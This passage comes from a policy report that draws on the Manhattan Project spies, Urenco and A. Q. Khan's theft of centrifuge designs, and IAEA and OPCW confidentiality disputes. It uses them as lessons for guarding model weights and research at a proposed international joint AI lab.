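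Carr calls producing the nuclear material arguably the hardest part of making a bomb. The Soviet Union had to find uranium ore, build reactors and extract plutonium from the reactor fuel. A drawing of the finished weapon did little to speed this up. If plutonium took longer to obtain than a working design, the Soviet Union would have had to wait for it even with a perfect copy of the design. In that case, the spies saved less time than the value of their documents suggests.

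Some of the stolen information did help with production. The United States had built three plants to separate uranium, each using a different process, and one process was far better than the others. Fuchs supplied details of it, so the Soviet Union could avoid some of the American mistakes. But the first Soviet bomb, like the American design it copied, used plutonium, so this information probably helped later weapons more than the 1949 test. The argument about materials makes Laurence's claim of a ten-year saving look implausible, but it is compatible with a saving of a year or two.

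Soviet scientists valued the help. Carr quotes Yuli Khariton, one of the most senior, who wrote after the Cold War that the Soviet people should be "deeply grateful" to Fuchs.

### Secret from the public, known to Stalin

By July 1945, Soviet intelligence had been following atomic bomb research for nearly four years, while most members of Congress still knew nothing about it. At the Potsdam conference that month, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new and exceptionally destructive bomb. Stalin said he was glad and hoped the Americans would use it. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, wrongly concluded that Stalin had not grasped the bomb's importance.

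The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought it unfair to say that the project had hidden the bomb only from Americans, because the Axis powers had also been largely unaware of it. But the committee acknowledged that trying to hide the bomb from the Axis powers had weakened the defence against the Soviet Union. To conceal the project's existence, security officers had to stop every worker from talking, however little that worker knew, so they could not concentrate on the people who could help a rival most.

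The committee estimated that about 200,000 people took part in the three countries, of whom only a few hundred knew enough to give the Soviet Union sweeping and vital information. The spies Fuchs, Hall, May and Pontecorvo were all physicists with valuable access. If 400 people had comparable knowledge, these four made up 1% of them. Over five years, that is 1 in 500 a year, 20 times the illustrative rate used earlier to estimate a joint lab's insider risk. The rate might be lower today, because many of the wartime spies believed in communism and the Soviet Union was then an ally. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* records that Fuchs thought the Soviets had a right to know about the bomb. Still, this rate is more relevant to a joint lab than the silence of 130,000 workers, most of whom knew little that would have helped a rival.

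Hiding the project from the public could also protect the spies. Security officials knew that Clarence Hiskey, a scientist at the Chicago laboratory, was meeting the Soviet agent Arthur Adams, who later escaped. According to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, they worried that arrests would publicise the project before the bomb was ready, upset an ally, and force them to defend searches made without warrants.

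A joint lab set up by a public treaty would not need to hide its existence, so it could concentrate its security on the people closest to the models and methods. It could also prosecute a suspected spy without giving away that the lab existed, though a trial might still expose technical secrets or how investigators had found the suspect, as the American government feared in Hall's case.

### Bomb plans and model weights

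After the first American test, the Soviet Union needed four years to produce a bomb. The owners of a stolen AI model might have much less time to respond, because the copy is a finished product and a major rival may already have enough chips to run it, whereas the Soviet Union had to build its plutonium industry from scratch. A stolen model is also easier to verify, since anyone with a working copy can test it, while Soviet scientists could check what Fuchs had told them against Hall's information.

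Algorithmic secrets are closer to bomb plans, because a rival still has to build something with them. A stolen training method may save the rival from expensive failures, as Fuchs's information about uranium separation did for the Soviet Union. The wartime cases are therefore strongest as evidence about how people leak ideas.

The wartime security system would be harder to apply to AI. Los Alamos could keep its scientists in an isolated town partly because there were few other places to do the work. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that engineers asked to move to rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. MAGIC's ban on frontier research elsewhere would remove that alternative, but engineers might then leave the field or work for a country outside the ban.

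AI is easier to protect in other ways. Fuchs could give Gold a packet of papers, while moving a terabyte of weights through a tightly limited connection could take months. Stolen models also go out of date faster. The 1945 bomb design was still worth building in 1949, but a four-year-old AI model would be far behind today's frontier, so a company that improves its models quickly can recover some of its lead after a theft. A joint lab meant to slow progress could not rely on rapid improvement, because the longer it paused to make a model safe, the longer a stolen copy would remain among the most capable in the world.

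## How well did multinational nuclear ventures guard their designs?

Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for power stations, is a closer precedent for a joint lab than the Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran with British and Canadian participation. The Netherlands, Britain and West Germany founded Urenco as equal partners, and all three had to keep its technology secret. The company has done well commercially. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) put its share of the world market at nearly 30%. But its designs reached the nuclear programmes of several countries that its owners had promised not to help.

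Urenco uses gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall. This leaves the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in the lighter uranium that sustains a chain reaction. An operator can pass the gas through many centrifuges in turn to make reactor fuel or, by continuing for longer, the material for a bomb.

### The rules in the Treaty of Almelo

The three governments signed their founding treaty in March 1970 at Almelo, in the Netherlands. The treaty, printed in the UK government's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), gives a Joint Committee supervision of the venture. Each country has one vote, and every decision must be unanimous. No member can send the venture's information abroad, license it or export its equipment unless the other two agree. The three also promised that nothing from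 their collaboration would help a country without nuclear weapons to acquire them.

In a security annex, the members agreed on a common policy for classifying information and minimum standards for protecting it, but each country applies its own rules on its own territory, through an agency it chooses. The Joint Committee can ask these agencies for reports, but the annex gives it no inspectors. If someone leaks the venture's secrets, or a member reasonably suspects a leak, the committee must be told "without delay". Only the country where the leak happened may investigate and prosecute. The other two may submit evidence and are entitled to learn the outcome.

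The treaty also lets any member country leave with a year's notice after the first ten years, and the secrecy rules stay in force until the three countries agree on replacements. A joint AI lab could copy this clause, but departing researchers would still remember what they had learned.

### How Khan obtained the designs

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, collected Urenco's centrifuge secrets in the mid-1970s, although nobody knows exactly when he decided to take them. *Part 1: the Khan Affair* summarises a British government file that covers the case up to about October 1979.

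In 1972, Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that was a Urenco subcontractor. The British found no grounds to believe that he was collecting information for Pakistan in his first two years there. His job involved secret documents, but he was cleared only for "restricted" material, the lowest of the venture's four grades. According to the file, this was due to a misunderstanding, though another page records him as having clearance for secret material.

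Khan's work for FDO took him to the Almelo plant, where he spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge that Urenco planned to produce there. He also spent several days in a part of the site known as the "brain box", and people saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area. FDO let him take documents home to translate, and his wife helped. Because Khan was not a citizen of any of the three countries, his work on the project required the Joint Committee's approval, but nobody asked for it. The Dutch later forced a security officer into retirement over this.

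In 1975 officials became concerned and had Khan removed from centrifuge work. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*, an account from the period, reported that staff had caught him reading secret documents he had not been told to translate. He left for Pakistan in late 1975. From there he asked former colleagues and contractors for more information, while Pakistan bought electrical equipment and 6,200 steel tubes that were probably meant for centrifuges. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, gives the number of tubes as 6,500. Khan could still visit the Netherlands, and he went to the factory that made the tubes. According to the British file, it became known only in 1979 how serious his actions were.

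The file also shows a gap in the vetting rules. Officials assumed that anyone cleared to see classified papers could also be shown information useful for making a bomb. They did not separately consider whether that person's home country might want a bomb, and in the mid-1970s they may not have seen Pakistan as a risk. A single check at the start of a job also could not account for later events, such as India's nuclear test in May 1974, which gave a Pakistani engineer with access to centrifuge designs a new reason to take them home.

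### What the Dutch records add

*Part 1* warns that the file gives only one government's view. Britain, as a partner, had an interest in treating the affair as a Dutch failure. Dutch sources largely confirm the sequence of events but disagree about how much Khan learned and when people should have noticed.

The interior minister gave the mildest account, recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten* (1979), a report by the intelligence committee of the Dutch lower house. The minister said that the security service had made only a simple administrative check on Khan because his post was of low sensitivity, and that his metal studies had not exposed him to vital information. A second inquiry in 1975 had not established that he had obtained any. But the minister also acknowledged that Khan had since been found to have spent two weeks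 translating at Almelo in the autumn of 1974. The economics ministry was responsible for protecting the project and the interior ministry for the quality of the vetting, but committee members doubted that everyone understood this division.

A secret government report from the same year was much more damaging. It concluded that Khan had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges, probably including the 4M, then the most modern type, according to *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe bekend* (2005), by the Dutch broadcaster VPRO. An appendix listed his assignments on the 4M, including translating reports on how to manufacture it. He had volunteered his wife for the translation work.

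The Dutch parliament received an edited version of the 1979 report on Khan in 1980. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* recounts that this version left out the 4M and said there was no conclusive proof that Khan had passed on secrets, although Pakistan had plausibly gained sensitive knowledge and saved considerable time. The government released the 1979 report only in December 2005. Britain and West Germany had received a draft for comment in 1979, so Urenco's foreign owners may have known more about the Dutch failure than most Dutch members of parliament.

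In a January 2006 debate in the Dutch House of Representatives, the economics minister still maintained that Khan had probably taken no blueprints, only contacts and knowledge of Urenco's suppliers. This is hard to reconcile with what inspectors found in Iran three years earlier. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) reports that the inspectors recognised a modified version of an obviously Dutch centrifuge design.

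Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, became suspicious of Khan long before 1979, so the claim that nobody understood the seriousness of the affair until then is also too generous. Ministerie van BZK's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo from the Dutch interior ministry, accepts that Veerman twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously in 1975 to report a foreign colleague. In September 1976 he described his suspicions in detail to the parent company's directors, with an officer of the Dutch security service present. Khan had asked Veerman to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and had offered him free tickets to Pakistan. In 1977 Khan wrote from abroad to request photographs of secret material, and Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. FDO dismissed Veerman the following year. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority later found that the dismissal was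 probably connected to his warnings.

Veerman's accounts of the dates vary, and the memo left some conflicts unresolved. But by September 1976, a company and a government service in the Netherlands had both heard a specific accusation. The treaty gave employees no way to take such a warning to the Joint Committee. A joint lab could do better by letting staff report suspicions to an office where every owner has a representative, so that an employer or government embarrassed by the news could not hide it from the other owners.

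The Netherlands also failed to punish Khan. A court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had sent the summons to the wrong address. They did not try again, since Pakistan would not have handed him over. According to Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005), former Dutch prime minister Ruud Lubbers later said that the Dutch had held back in 1975 and 1986 because the CIA wanted to learn more by watching Khan. The Dutch justice minister knew of no source that confirmed this. If Lubbers was right, the Dutch let Khan go as a favour to the United States, although he was suspected of stealing secrets that belonged to three countries. The treaty left that decision to the Dutch alone.

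### Where the designs went

In *Rethinking Multinational Consortia*, the nuclear weapons policy specialist Pollack (2011) asks whether there has been "a bigger disaster for nonproliferation" than Urenco. Pollack lists Brazil, Iraq, Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea as countries that gained from Urenco's technology, and suspects there were others.

The list makes Urenco's security look somewhat worse than it was, because Khan's theft accounts for several of the names, and Urenco's owners had no say over who got the designs after Pakistan. Khan built a network of foreign suppliers for Pakistan's centrifuge programme in the 1970s and later used it to sell the technology abroad. Albright and Hinderstein date the first major sale, to Iran, to 1987. Libya bought 20 complete centrifuges and parts for another 200 in 1997. It then ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type, enough to make material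 for more than ten bombs a year. There is strong evidence that North Korea also received centrifuge technology from Khan, though North Korea denied it when Albright and Hinderstein wrote.

Libya never finished its plant. The 10,000 centrifuges needed about a million components, and in October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship that was carrying some of them. Libya gave up its nuclear programme that December. Governments would have no shipment to intercept if an AI model were stolen, because the thief could send it to a buyer over the internet.

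### Shared ownership or Dutch carelessness?

Much of the evidence suggests that the security failures were Dutch. A Dutch subcontractor employed Khan, Dutch agencies vetted him, and a Dutch company let him take papers home. The Netherlands had worked on centrifuges before Urenco existed, so it might well have hired him for a national project. Shared ownership even added a safeguard, since Britain or West Germany could have refused to approve him. This safeguard failed because it depended on the Dutch to request their approval.

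But shared ownership made the same carelessness more damaging. Khan saw the German design because the partners were pooling their technology and needed someone to translate it. If the three countries had kept their programmes separate, a lapse in Amsterdam would have exposed only Dutch work. Equipment found in Libya suggests that both Dutch and German designs spread. In *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*, the Los Angeles Times cited diplomats who said inspectors there had seen two types of centrifuge equipment, clearly based on designs from Urenco's Dutch unit and its German affiliate.

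Germany, like the Netherlands, lost secrets. Hibbs and Rengifo report thefts for Iraq as well as Pakistan, and Pollack mentions German engineers alongside Dutch ones. Iraq's help came largely from Germans who had worked for a Urenco contractor and sold their knowledge in the late 1980s, a decade after the Khan affair should have put every owner on guard. Two of Urenco's three owners therefore had serious leaks, both through contractors, where the partners' joint supervision was weakest. For a joint AI lab, the equivalent contractors would be the companies that supply its chips, label its data or test its models.

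National programmes have not done clearly better. At least three of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos were American. More dangerous material came out of Pakistan's programme, which had a single owner, than ever came out of Urenco. Khan's network supplied Libya with nearly all the drawings for a nuclear warhead of a type that China had tested in 1966. China had apparently given the design to Pakistan in the early 1980s, so it passed through two national programmes on its way to Libya. In the late 1980s Khan and his colleagues also published articles containing centrifuge details that Western governments considered classified. Khan claimed to have acted without his government's knowledge, which many experts doubt.

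National and multinational programmes seem to fail in different ways. A single government can decide to give its technology to a friendly country, as China appears to have done, or tolerate an official who sells it. No government in Urenco could lawfully transfer the technology without the other two agreeing, and no one has shown that any of them did. This is an advantage, but it did not stop individuals from stealing. There are too few programmes of either kind to tell which has the higher rate of theft.

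### Von Hippel's case for sharing

The physicist Frank von Hippel draws the opposite lesson from Urenco. In a March 2011 article that Pollack quotes, he proposed placing every enrichment plant in the world under multinational control, with Urenco as the model. He argued that having several owners would make it harder for any one country to "divert the material to military ends", and harder for countries such as Iran to justify plants of their own.

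Pollack finds the idea attractive in principle but objects to the example. Von Hippel wants to stop an owner from secretly using a declared plant to make bomb material, and no owner is known to have done this at Urenco. Foreign partners on the site would have a good chance of noticing, because the plant would have to be run differently and uranium would go missing from the accounts. Pollack, however, is concerned with the designs, which a thief can copy without affecting the plant. A country with the designs can then build a secret plant with no partners watching.

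Both risks would exist at a joint AI lab. Foreign partners could help prevent a member from using the lab's computers for a forbidden training run, since a large run takes up thousands of chips for weeks and colleagues would probably see it in the schedules and power use. This is the AI counterpart of diverting uranium, and von Hippel's argument applies to it fairly well. Foreign partners would offer much less protection for weights and training methods, because a member could take copies home without any chips going missing from the lab.

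Pollack says North Korea got its reprocessing technology from Eurochemic, a European consortium that reprocessed used nuclear fuel at a plant in Belgium. Reprocessing is a chemical treatment that extracts plutonium, which can also be used in bombs. The technology got out without any theft. By 1970, according to a 1994 trade press report that Pollack quotes, Eurochemic had published schematic blueprints, flow charts and operating results. A German official said there was "no secret about this work".

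Eurochemic's members treated reprocessing as ordinary industrial science and made openness their policy, so better guards would have made no difference. An AI centre modelled on CERN could make the same mistake with a training method that seemed harmless at first. It would need to give decisions about what to publish as much attention as physical security, and partners who wanted credit for their scientists' work might press for publication too early.

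### Machines the host may not open

Urenco's owners have since become more careful. Since at least the mid-1990s they have shared a data protection system, which their counterintelligence and police services support. They have also reduced the number of people who need to know the designs. In 2006 Urenco's centrifuge technology passed to a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC). When Hibbs and Rengifo wrote, Urenco and the French nuclear company Areva each owned half of ETC. ETC develops and makes the centrifuges, and the enrichment companies operate them as "black boxes", without access to the technology inside.

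Under a treaty signed at Cardiff in 2005, the governments of Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands oversee the secrets of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC) through a committee on which its shareholders have no seat. The shareholders may receive only the classified information they need to run their plants safely. The treaty text, published by the UK government, extends the secrecy rules to information "incorporated in centrifuge plant equipment", so the rules cover the machines as well as the drawings. Under a separate treaty, the United States has hosted a Urenco plant in New Mexico since 2010, but ETC keeps control of the designs.

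Hibbs and Rengifo describe "gray" areas in the black-box arrangement, where ETC has shown limited design information to safety regulators and to people building centrifuges for the plants. In the United States, a small number of staff at the nuclear regulator and at Urenco's American subsidiary saw this information. Hibbs and Rengifo judge the protections relatively robust, but they have not yet faced a difficult test. The United States and France already have nuclear weapons and long experience of enrichment, so they have little reason to steal a centrifuge design. A host that badly wanted the design would put far more pressure on the arrangement.

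Investors may resist security controls. When Urenco's shareholders were preparing to sell in 2013, the Dutch government wanted to keep the power to veto buyers, dismiss directors who endangered security and take away shareholders' votes. Other shareholders and interested buyers said these conditions would make the company unattractive. If a joint AI lab required countries to pay for machines they could not inspect, they might object in a similar way.

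An AI black box might be a set of sealed racks of chips in a member's own data centre. The joint lab would load the encrypted model and control the key, while the member would supply the building and electricity and receive the model's answers. Members could then benefit from a model without learning how to build it. This would fit RAND's design for centres that only run finished models, and a plan like MAGIC, in which most members stay outside the secret research.

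A chip holding model weights would need a stronger seal than a centrifuge does. A host that forced open a centrifuge would have one machine and would still have to learn how to make its parts to a very high precision, but a host that extracted the weights from a chip could make as many copies as it liked. The lab would, however, have a form of control that ETC lacks. Centrifuges can keep spinning after a host has expelled the supplier, at least until they need spare parts. Chips that needed the lab's permission each day would stop, unless the host had found a way around that requirement.

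The gray areas would probably be wider for AI too. A nuclear regulator can check a plant against well-understood dangers, such as a leak of uranium gas, without knowing much about the centrifuge. Nobody yet knows how to show that an advanced AI model is safe by examining only its answers, so a host's regulator might reasonably ask to examine the weights. Hardware also fails often, so the lab would need its own technicians at every site to open the racks, or would have to let the host's staff replace whole sealed units and send the broken ones back.

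A black box also doesn't keep secrets from the people who create the technology. ETC's engineers have to know how a centrifuge works, and a joint lab's researchers would have to know how to train its models. Khan worked on the development side, for a laboratory that developed manufacturing techniques, so sealing the machines at Almelo would not have stopped him from taking the reports home.

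## Can international inspectorates keep the secrets they are given?

Urenco's three owners were allies, and each guarded the company's secrets on its own territory. International inspectorates, by contrast, hold sensitive information about governments that may be one another's enemies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, enforces the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Both send inspectors into factories, laboratories and sometimes military sites, so governments want to know what happens to the information inspectors take away.

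### Knowing as little as possible

Both organisations protect secrets mainly by not collecting them. The IAEA's 1972 standard agreement, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, allows the agency to ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors must be willing to study the drawings on the state's premises and leave them there. The agency may not pass what it learns to other states, but it may give specific details to its governing board and to staff who need them.

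The agency also needs a state's consent before it assigns an inspector there, and the state can object later. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the director general can take the matter to the board. The Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement from 1997, gives a state three months to reject an inspector. If the state doesn't respond in that time, it is considered to have accepted.

The protocol opens more places to inspectors, usually at 24 hours' notice. In return, a state can ask for managed access, which limits what inspectors see during a visit. Hosts might cover a machine, switch off a screen or fix the route. At Urenco's plants, for example, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice but follow paths agreed in advance. The limits must still let inspectors give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

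Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, a state decides which of its own information is confidential, and the organisation's head can add to the list. The OPCW's policy on confidentiality (OPCW, 1997) classifies this information as restricted, protected or highly protected. Each job description specifies how much confidential information the post requires. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see information about its territory. Inspectors may not record anything they happen to notice that is unrelated to the treaty, and they can leave photographs and plans locked up at the inspected site. In 2008 guidance, the OPCW told governments to deliver confidential declarations by hand, by appointment, in front of two staff members, and ruled out email, post and couriers.

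OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave. If a state alleges a leak, the director-general must promptly investigate, and in serious cases can waive an employee's immunity from prosecution. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a state and the organisation. Under Urenco's treaty, only the country where a leak happened could investigate it. The OPCW accepts no liability for leaks by its staff, so a company that loses a trade secret this way cannot claim compensation from it.

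The OPCW also legitimately shares much of the information it holds. It routinely gives each member the others' declarations, so that all of them can judge whether the treaty is working. Its 193 members promise to protect what they receive and must explain how they do so if asked, but the OPCW does not control the ministries that handle it.

### Why secrecy can bring in more information

Governments often learn of a rival's secret weapons work through a satellite, an intercepted message or an agent. If they publish the evidence, the rival may work out where it came from and cut off the source, so governments often keep quiet. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), argue that an international organisation can solve this problem if it keeps secrets well. It can study the evidence in private, send inspectors, and announce only what they find.

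The book uses statistics, interviews and archives to apply this argument to nuclear weapons, war crimes, trade disputes and foreign investment. The nuclear evidence comes from an earlier article, *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), for which Carnegie and Carson collected data on the intelligence states had disclosed and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. According to PoliSciData's summary, they found that member states shared more intelligence after the IAEA became better at protecting it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

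The first result fits the argument. The second is harder to attribute to secrecy, because the agency changed in other ways at about the same time. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a large nuclear programme in Iraq that inspectors had missed, the IAEA became more willing to use intelligence and sought wider access to sites. According to a statement published by the Acronym Institute in about 1997, the agency was updating its confidentiality rules because some of its new inspection measures were sensitive. Better access could have deterred secret facilities even if the confidentiality rules had stayed the same.

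Carnegie and Carson also warn that a state that supplies secret evidence gains influence over whom the organisation investigates, and that the accused state may never see the evidence. The countries with the best intelligence services gain most.

The research suggests that if members of a joint lab hesitate to warn its security office about suspected spies, a small unit with a reputation for protecting sources might receive more warnings. But the United States could then have another member's best scientist removed on evidence that nobody else was allowed to check.

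### When monitoring looks like spying

Confidentiality rules are little help when the governments behind the inspectors are the threat. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring thorough enough to catch a state cheating may also show where its forces are and how to attack them. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring is enough to reassure one side and safe for the other to allow, and often no such level exists. They find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in the arms competition between the two world wars, and in the Cold War.

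Better technology does not necessarily make agreement easier. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can improve both verification and espionage, so a state may have more to fear from an agreement that uses them. In the late 1990s, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments that would measure the material in a sealed container and display only whether it passed, but they never put the instruments into regular use.

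An essay in War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI. It adds that some arms treaties rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable, but that rivals may have no such reason for restraint in an AI race that could give the winner a lasting monopoly. Inspecting data centres is riskier still because the same chips may serve an army, a bank and a research laboratory, so an inspector looking for a forbidden training run could learn about all three.

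Iraq's experience in the 1990s shows why a government might fear inspectors. In 1991, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no intelligence service and borrowed experts, equipment and reconnaissance flights from governments, especially the United States. In the mid-1990s, it began listening to Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was hiding material from inspectors. Scott Ritter, one of the inspectors involved, later publicly described this work.

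In March 1999 the Washington Post reported a separate American operation, citing US government employees and documents describing it. The newspaper said US intelligence had spied on the Iraqi military for three years by using UNSCOM's teams as cover for agents and eavesdropping equipment, without telling UNSCOM. Rolf Ekéus, who had led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States had tried to use the inspections for its own purposes, including locating Saddam Hussein.

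UNSCOM's own eavesdropping is well established. The evidence for the separate American operation is strong, although it comes from press reports and former officials rather than a published official record. It is still disputed whether the information helped the United States and Britain choose targets when they bombed Iraq in December 1998.

The inspectors left just before that bombing, and Iraq kept inspectors out for nearly four years. When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM in 1999, it made the new inspectors UN employees instead of borrowing them from governments. A joint lab could do the same with its researchers, but it would also have to watch the equipment. A member that supplied the lab's network or alarm system would have the kind of opportunity to spy that the United States had in Iraq.

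### Break-ins and leaks

On April 13, 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers who had parked a hired car beside the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment inside for breaking into the building's wireless network. The organisation had just analysed the nerve agent used in England against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. The Netherlands expelled the four men and, in October, published photographs of the equipment and details from their devices. Russia called the trip routine, but the physical evidence makes this one of the best-documented attempts to break into an inspectorate. It failed because the host state's intelligence service was watching, protection the OPCW could not have provided for itself.

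In February 2020 the OPCW announced that an inquiry had found two of its own former inspectors in breach of confidentiality over its investigation of a suspected chemical attack at Douma, in Syria. Both had disagreed with the organisation's findings, and internal papers disputing those findings had become public. A researcher at an AI lab who thought a model was unsafe might likewise feel justified in breaking the rules, even if vetting had found no foreign loyalties.

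Later that year the Financial Times reported that Jan Marsalek, a fugitive executive of the payments company Wirecard, had shown traders in London confidential OPCW papers containing the formula for Novichok, the type of nerve agent used against Skripal. Austrian authorities investigated whether the papers had come from their foreign ministry. If they had, the OPCW's guards and locked cabinets could not have prevented the leak.

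The publicly confirmed intrusions at the IAEA look less serious. In November 2012 hackers published the contact details of more than 100 experts who had worked with the agency. The agency confirmed that the details came from an old server and said it believed no sensitive inspection data had been taken. In 2013 it disclosed that malware had infected some of its computers in Vienna, but again reported no loss from its inspection network. In 2011 the agency also looked into reports that Iranian officials had tampered with phones and laptops that inspectors left unattended during visits. Iran denied this, and the suspicion remains unproven.

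In a report to member states on May 31, 2025, the IAEA said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed confidential agency documents. NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation* quotes the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying that this went back a few years. Grossi denied that the papers were merely Iranian documents that Israel had seized and given to the agency. Iran called the accusation slanderous and said the agency had offered no proof. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2022, using files that Israel took from Tehran, that Iranian officials read internal agency papers in the 2000s and used them to prepare for inspectors' questions. The public evidence does not show whether Iran got the documents from a hacker, an insider or another government.

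### Iran's accusations against the agency

Ten days after the IAEA's report, the Iranian news agency Fars, quoting an unnamed intelligence source, claimed that captured Israeli files showed the IAEA had secretly passed Tehran's confidential letters to Israel. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran* relays the claim, along with an allegation that the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated.

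The documents that Iran released did not prove its allegation of leaking. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* found that those published by then were mainly correspondence by Israel's envoy to the agency and did not appear to deal directly with Grossi. After Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, sent Grossi letters accusing him of inaction and complicity, but not of leaking. The agency circulated them as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

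Iran barred Grossi from the country anyway. Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025) quotes an adviser to the parliament's speaker repeating the claim about the scientists' names and accusing inspectors of spying. In November 2026, Eslami was still accusing Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Anadolu Agency's *İran*. The claim that the agency leaked secrets to Israel remains an allegation.

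After an inspection of Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow on May 14, 2025, two IAEA inspectors took some pages of design information to Vienna instead of leaving them at the agency's workplace on the site. The agency returned the pages on May 26 and expressed regret. Iran called the inspectors' actions a breach of the safeguards agreement and withdrew permission for both to work there. In its September report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA replied that the pages described part of the plant's interior but contained nothing that compromised its security. It said that no breach of confidentiality had occurred and that Iran's decision was unjustified.

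The United States bombed Fordow less than six weeks after that inspection. No public evidence connects the pages to the attack, but the timing helps explain why Iran took the mistake so seriously.

Iran also complains that the agency's reports reach Western journalists before their official release. In Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), a Russian state media report, an Iranian spokesman calls this a deliberate flaw in how the agency is run. Journalists do see reports early. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) describes a confidential report that member states had received the same day. But any member state's delegation could have supplied it, so its disclosure does not show that agency staff were responsible or that the leak was planned. The agency often publishes such reports soon afterwards. It lifted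 the restrictions on its September and November 2025 reports eight days after their dates.

Iran Daily raised a more fundamental objection in December 2025, arguing that information from inspections goes to the agency's board, then to governments, and finally to Iran's enemies. The agency's rules allow the board to receive specific details, and the United States has a seat on it. A country at war with Iran could therefore learn something useful without anyone breaking a rule. A joint lab would have a similar problem if every owner had a representative on its security committee. The representatives would need to know about weaknesses in the building, and one of the owners might later want to attack or seize it.

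Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in July 2025. The agency had estimated in June that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, close to weapons grade. By November it had lost track of the enriched uranium at the bombed sites. The bombing was the immediate reason inspectors left, and Iran now keeps them away from those sites, citing the threat of further attacks. But distrust of how the agency handles information has made their return harder. Iran has also raised confidentiality in a letter about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, Associated Press reported. A reward that large could tempt an inspector as well as an Iranian official, and a rival could offer the same to a joint lab's staff.

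### From facts to the technology itself

Inspectorates mostly hold facts about dangerous technology, while a joint lab would hold the technology itself. An IAEA file might record how much uranium a plant has, how enriched it is and where the machines stand. An enemy could use this to plan an air strike but not to build a centrifuge. The Novichok formula is an exception, but a thief would still need the skill and materials to make the substance, whereas someone who stole an AI model would need only suitable chips to run it.

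When the IAEA has encountered nuclear weapon designs, it has tried to avoid holding them. After Libya revealed the warhead drawings from Khan's network, the agency put them under seal, and they went to the United States rather than to Vienna. The agency had experts from nuclear-armed countries examine the drawings. A joint AI lab could not send its most dangerous possession, the model, elsewhere because its staff would need it every day.

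For the same reason, the lab could not copy the inspectorates' main defence, which is to collect as little information as possible. The right to refuse individuals would also work differently. When Iran rejects an IAEA inspector, that person can still inspect other countries. At a lab where everyone works on the same model, a refusal by one owner would keep the person out altogether, and governments could use refusals to fill the staff with their own candidates.

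The OPCW's procedures for investigating leaks would transfer more easily to a joint lab. The lab could notify every owner of new clearances, require its director to investigate any owner's complaint, and use a commission to settle disputes that the director would be too compromised to judge. The inspectorates are an even closer model for inspectors who would check computing limits outside the lab, or who would inspect AI companies if there were no joint lab. These inspectors might need to count chips and examine records without ever holding a model's weights.

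An inspectorate can also survive more security failures than a joint lab can. The IAEA apparently went on inspecting Iran for years while Iranian officials were reading some of its confidential papers, whereas a joint lab could not undo even one theft of its best model.

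## What do biological programmes show about secrecy and containment?

Biological laboratories offer better evidence than nuclear ones about containment, because pathogens can escape by accident, through the air or in an infected worker, while bomb designs and inspectors' files leave a building only if someone takes them out. Biological programmes also show how much secrecy can hide, since for more than a decade the Soviet Union concealed both a huge biological weapons programme and the cause of an accident that killed dozens of people.

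### Biopreparat

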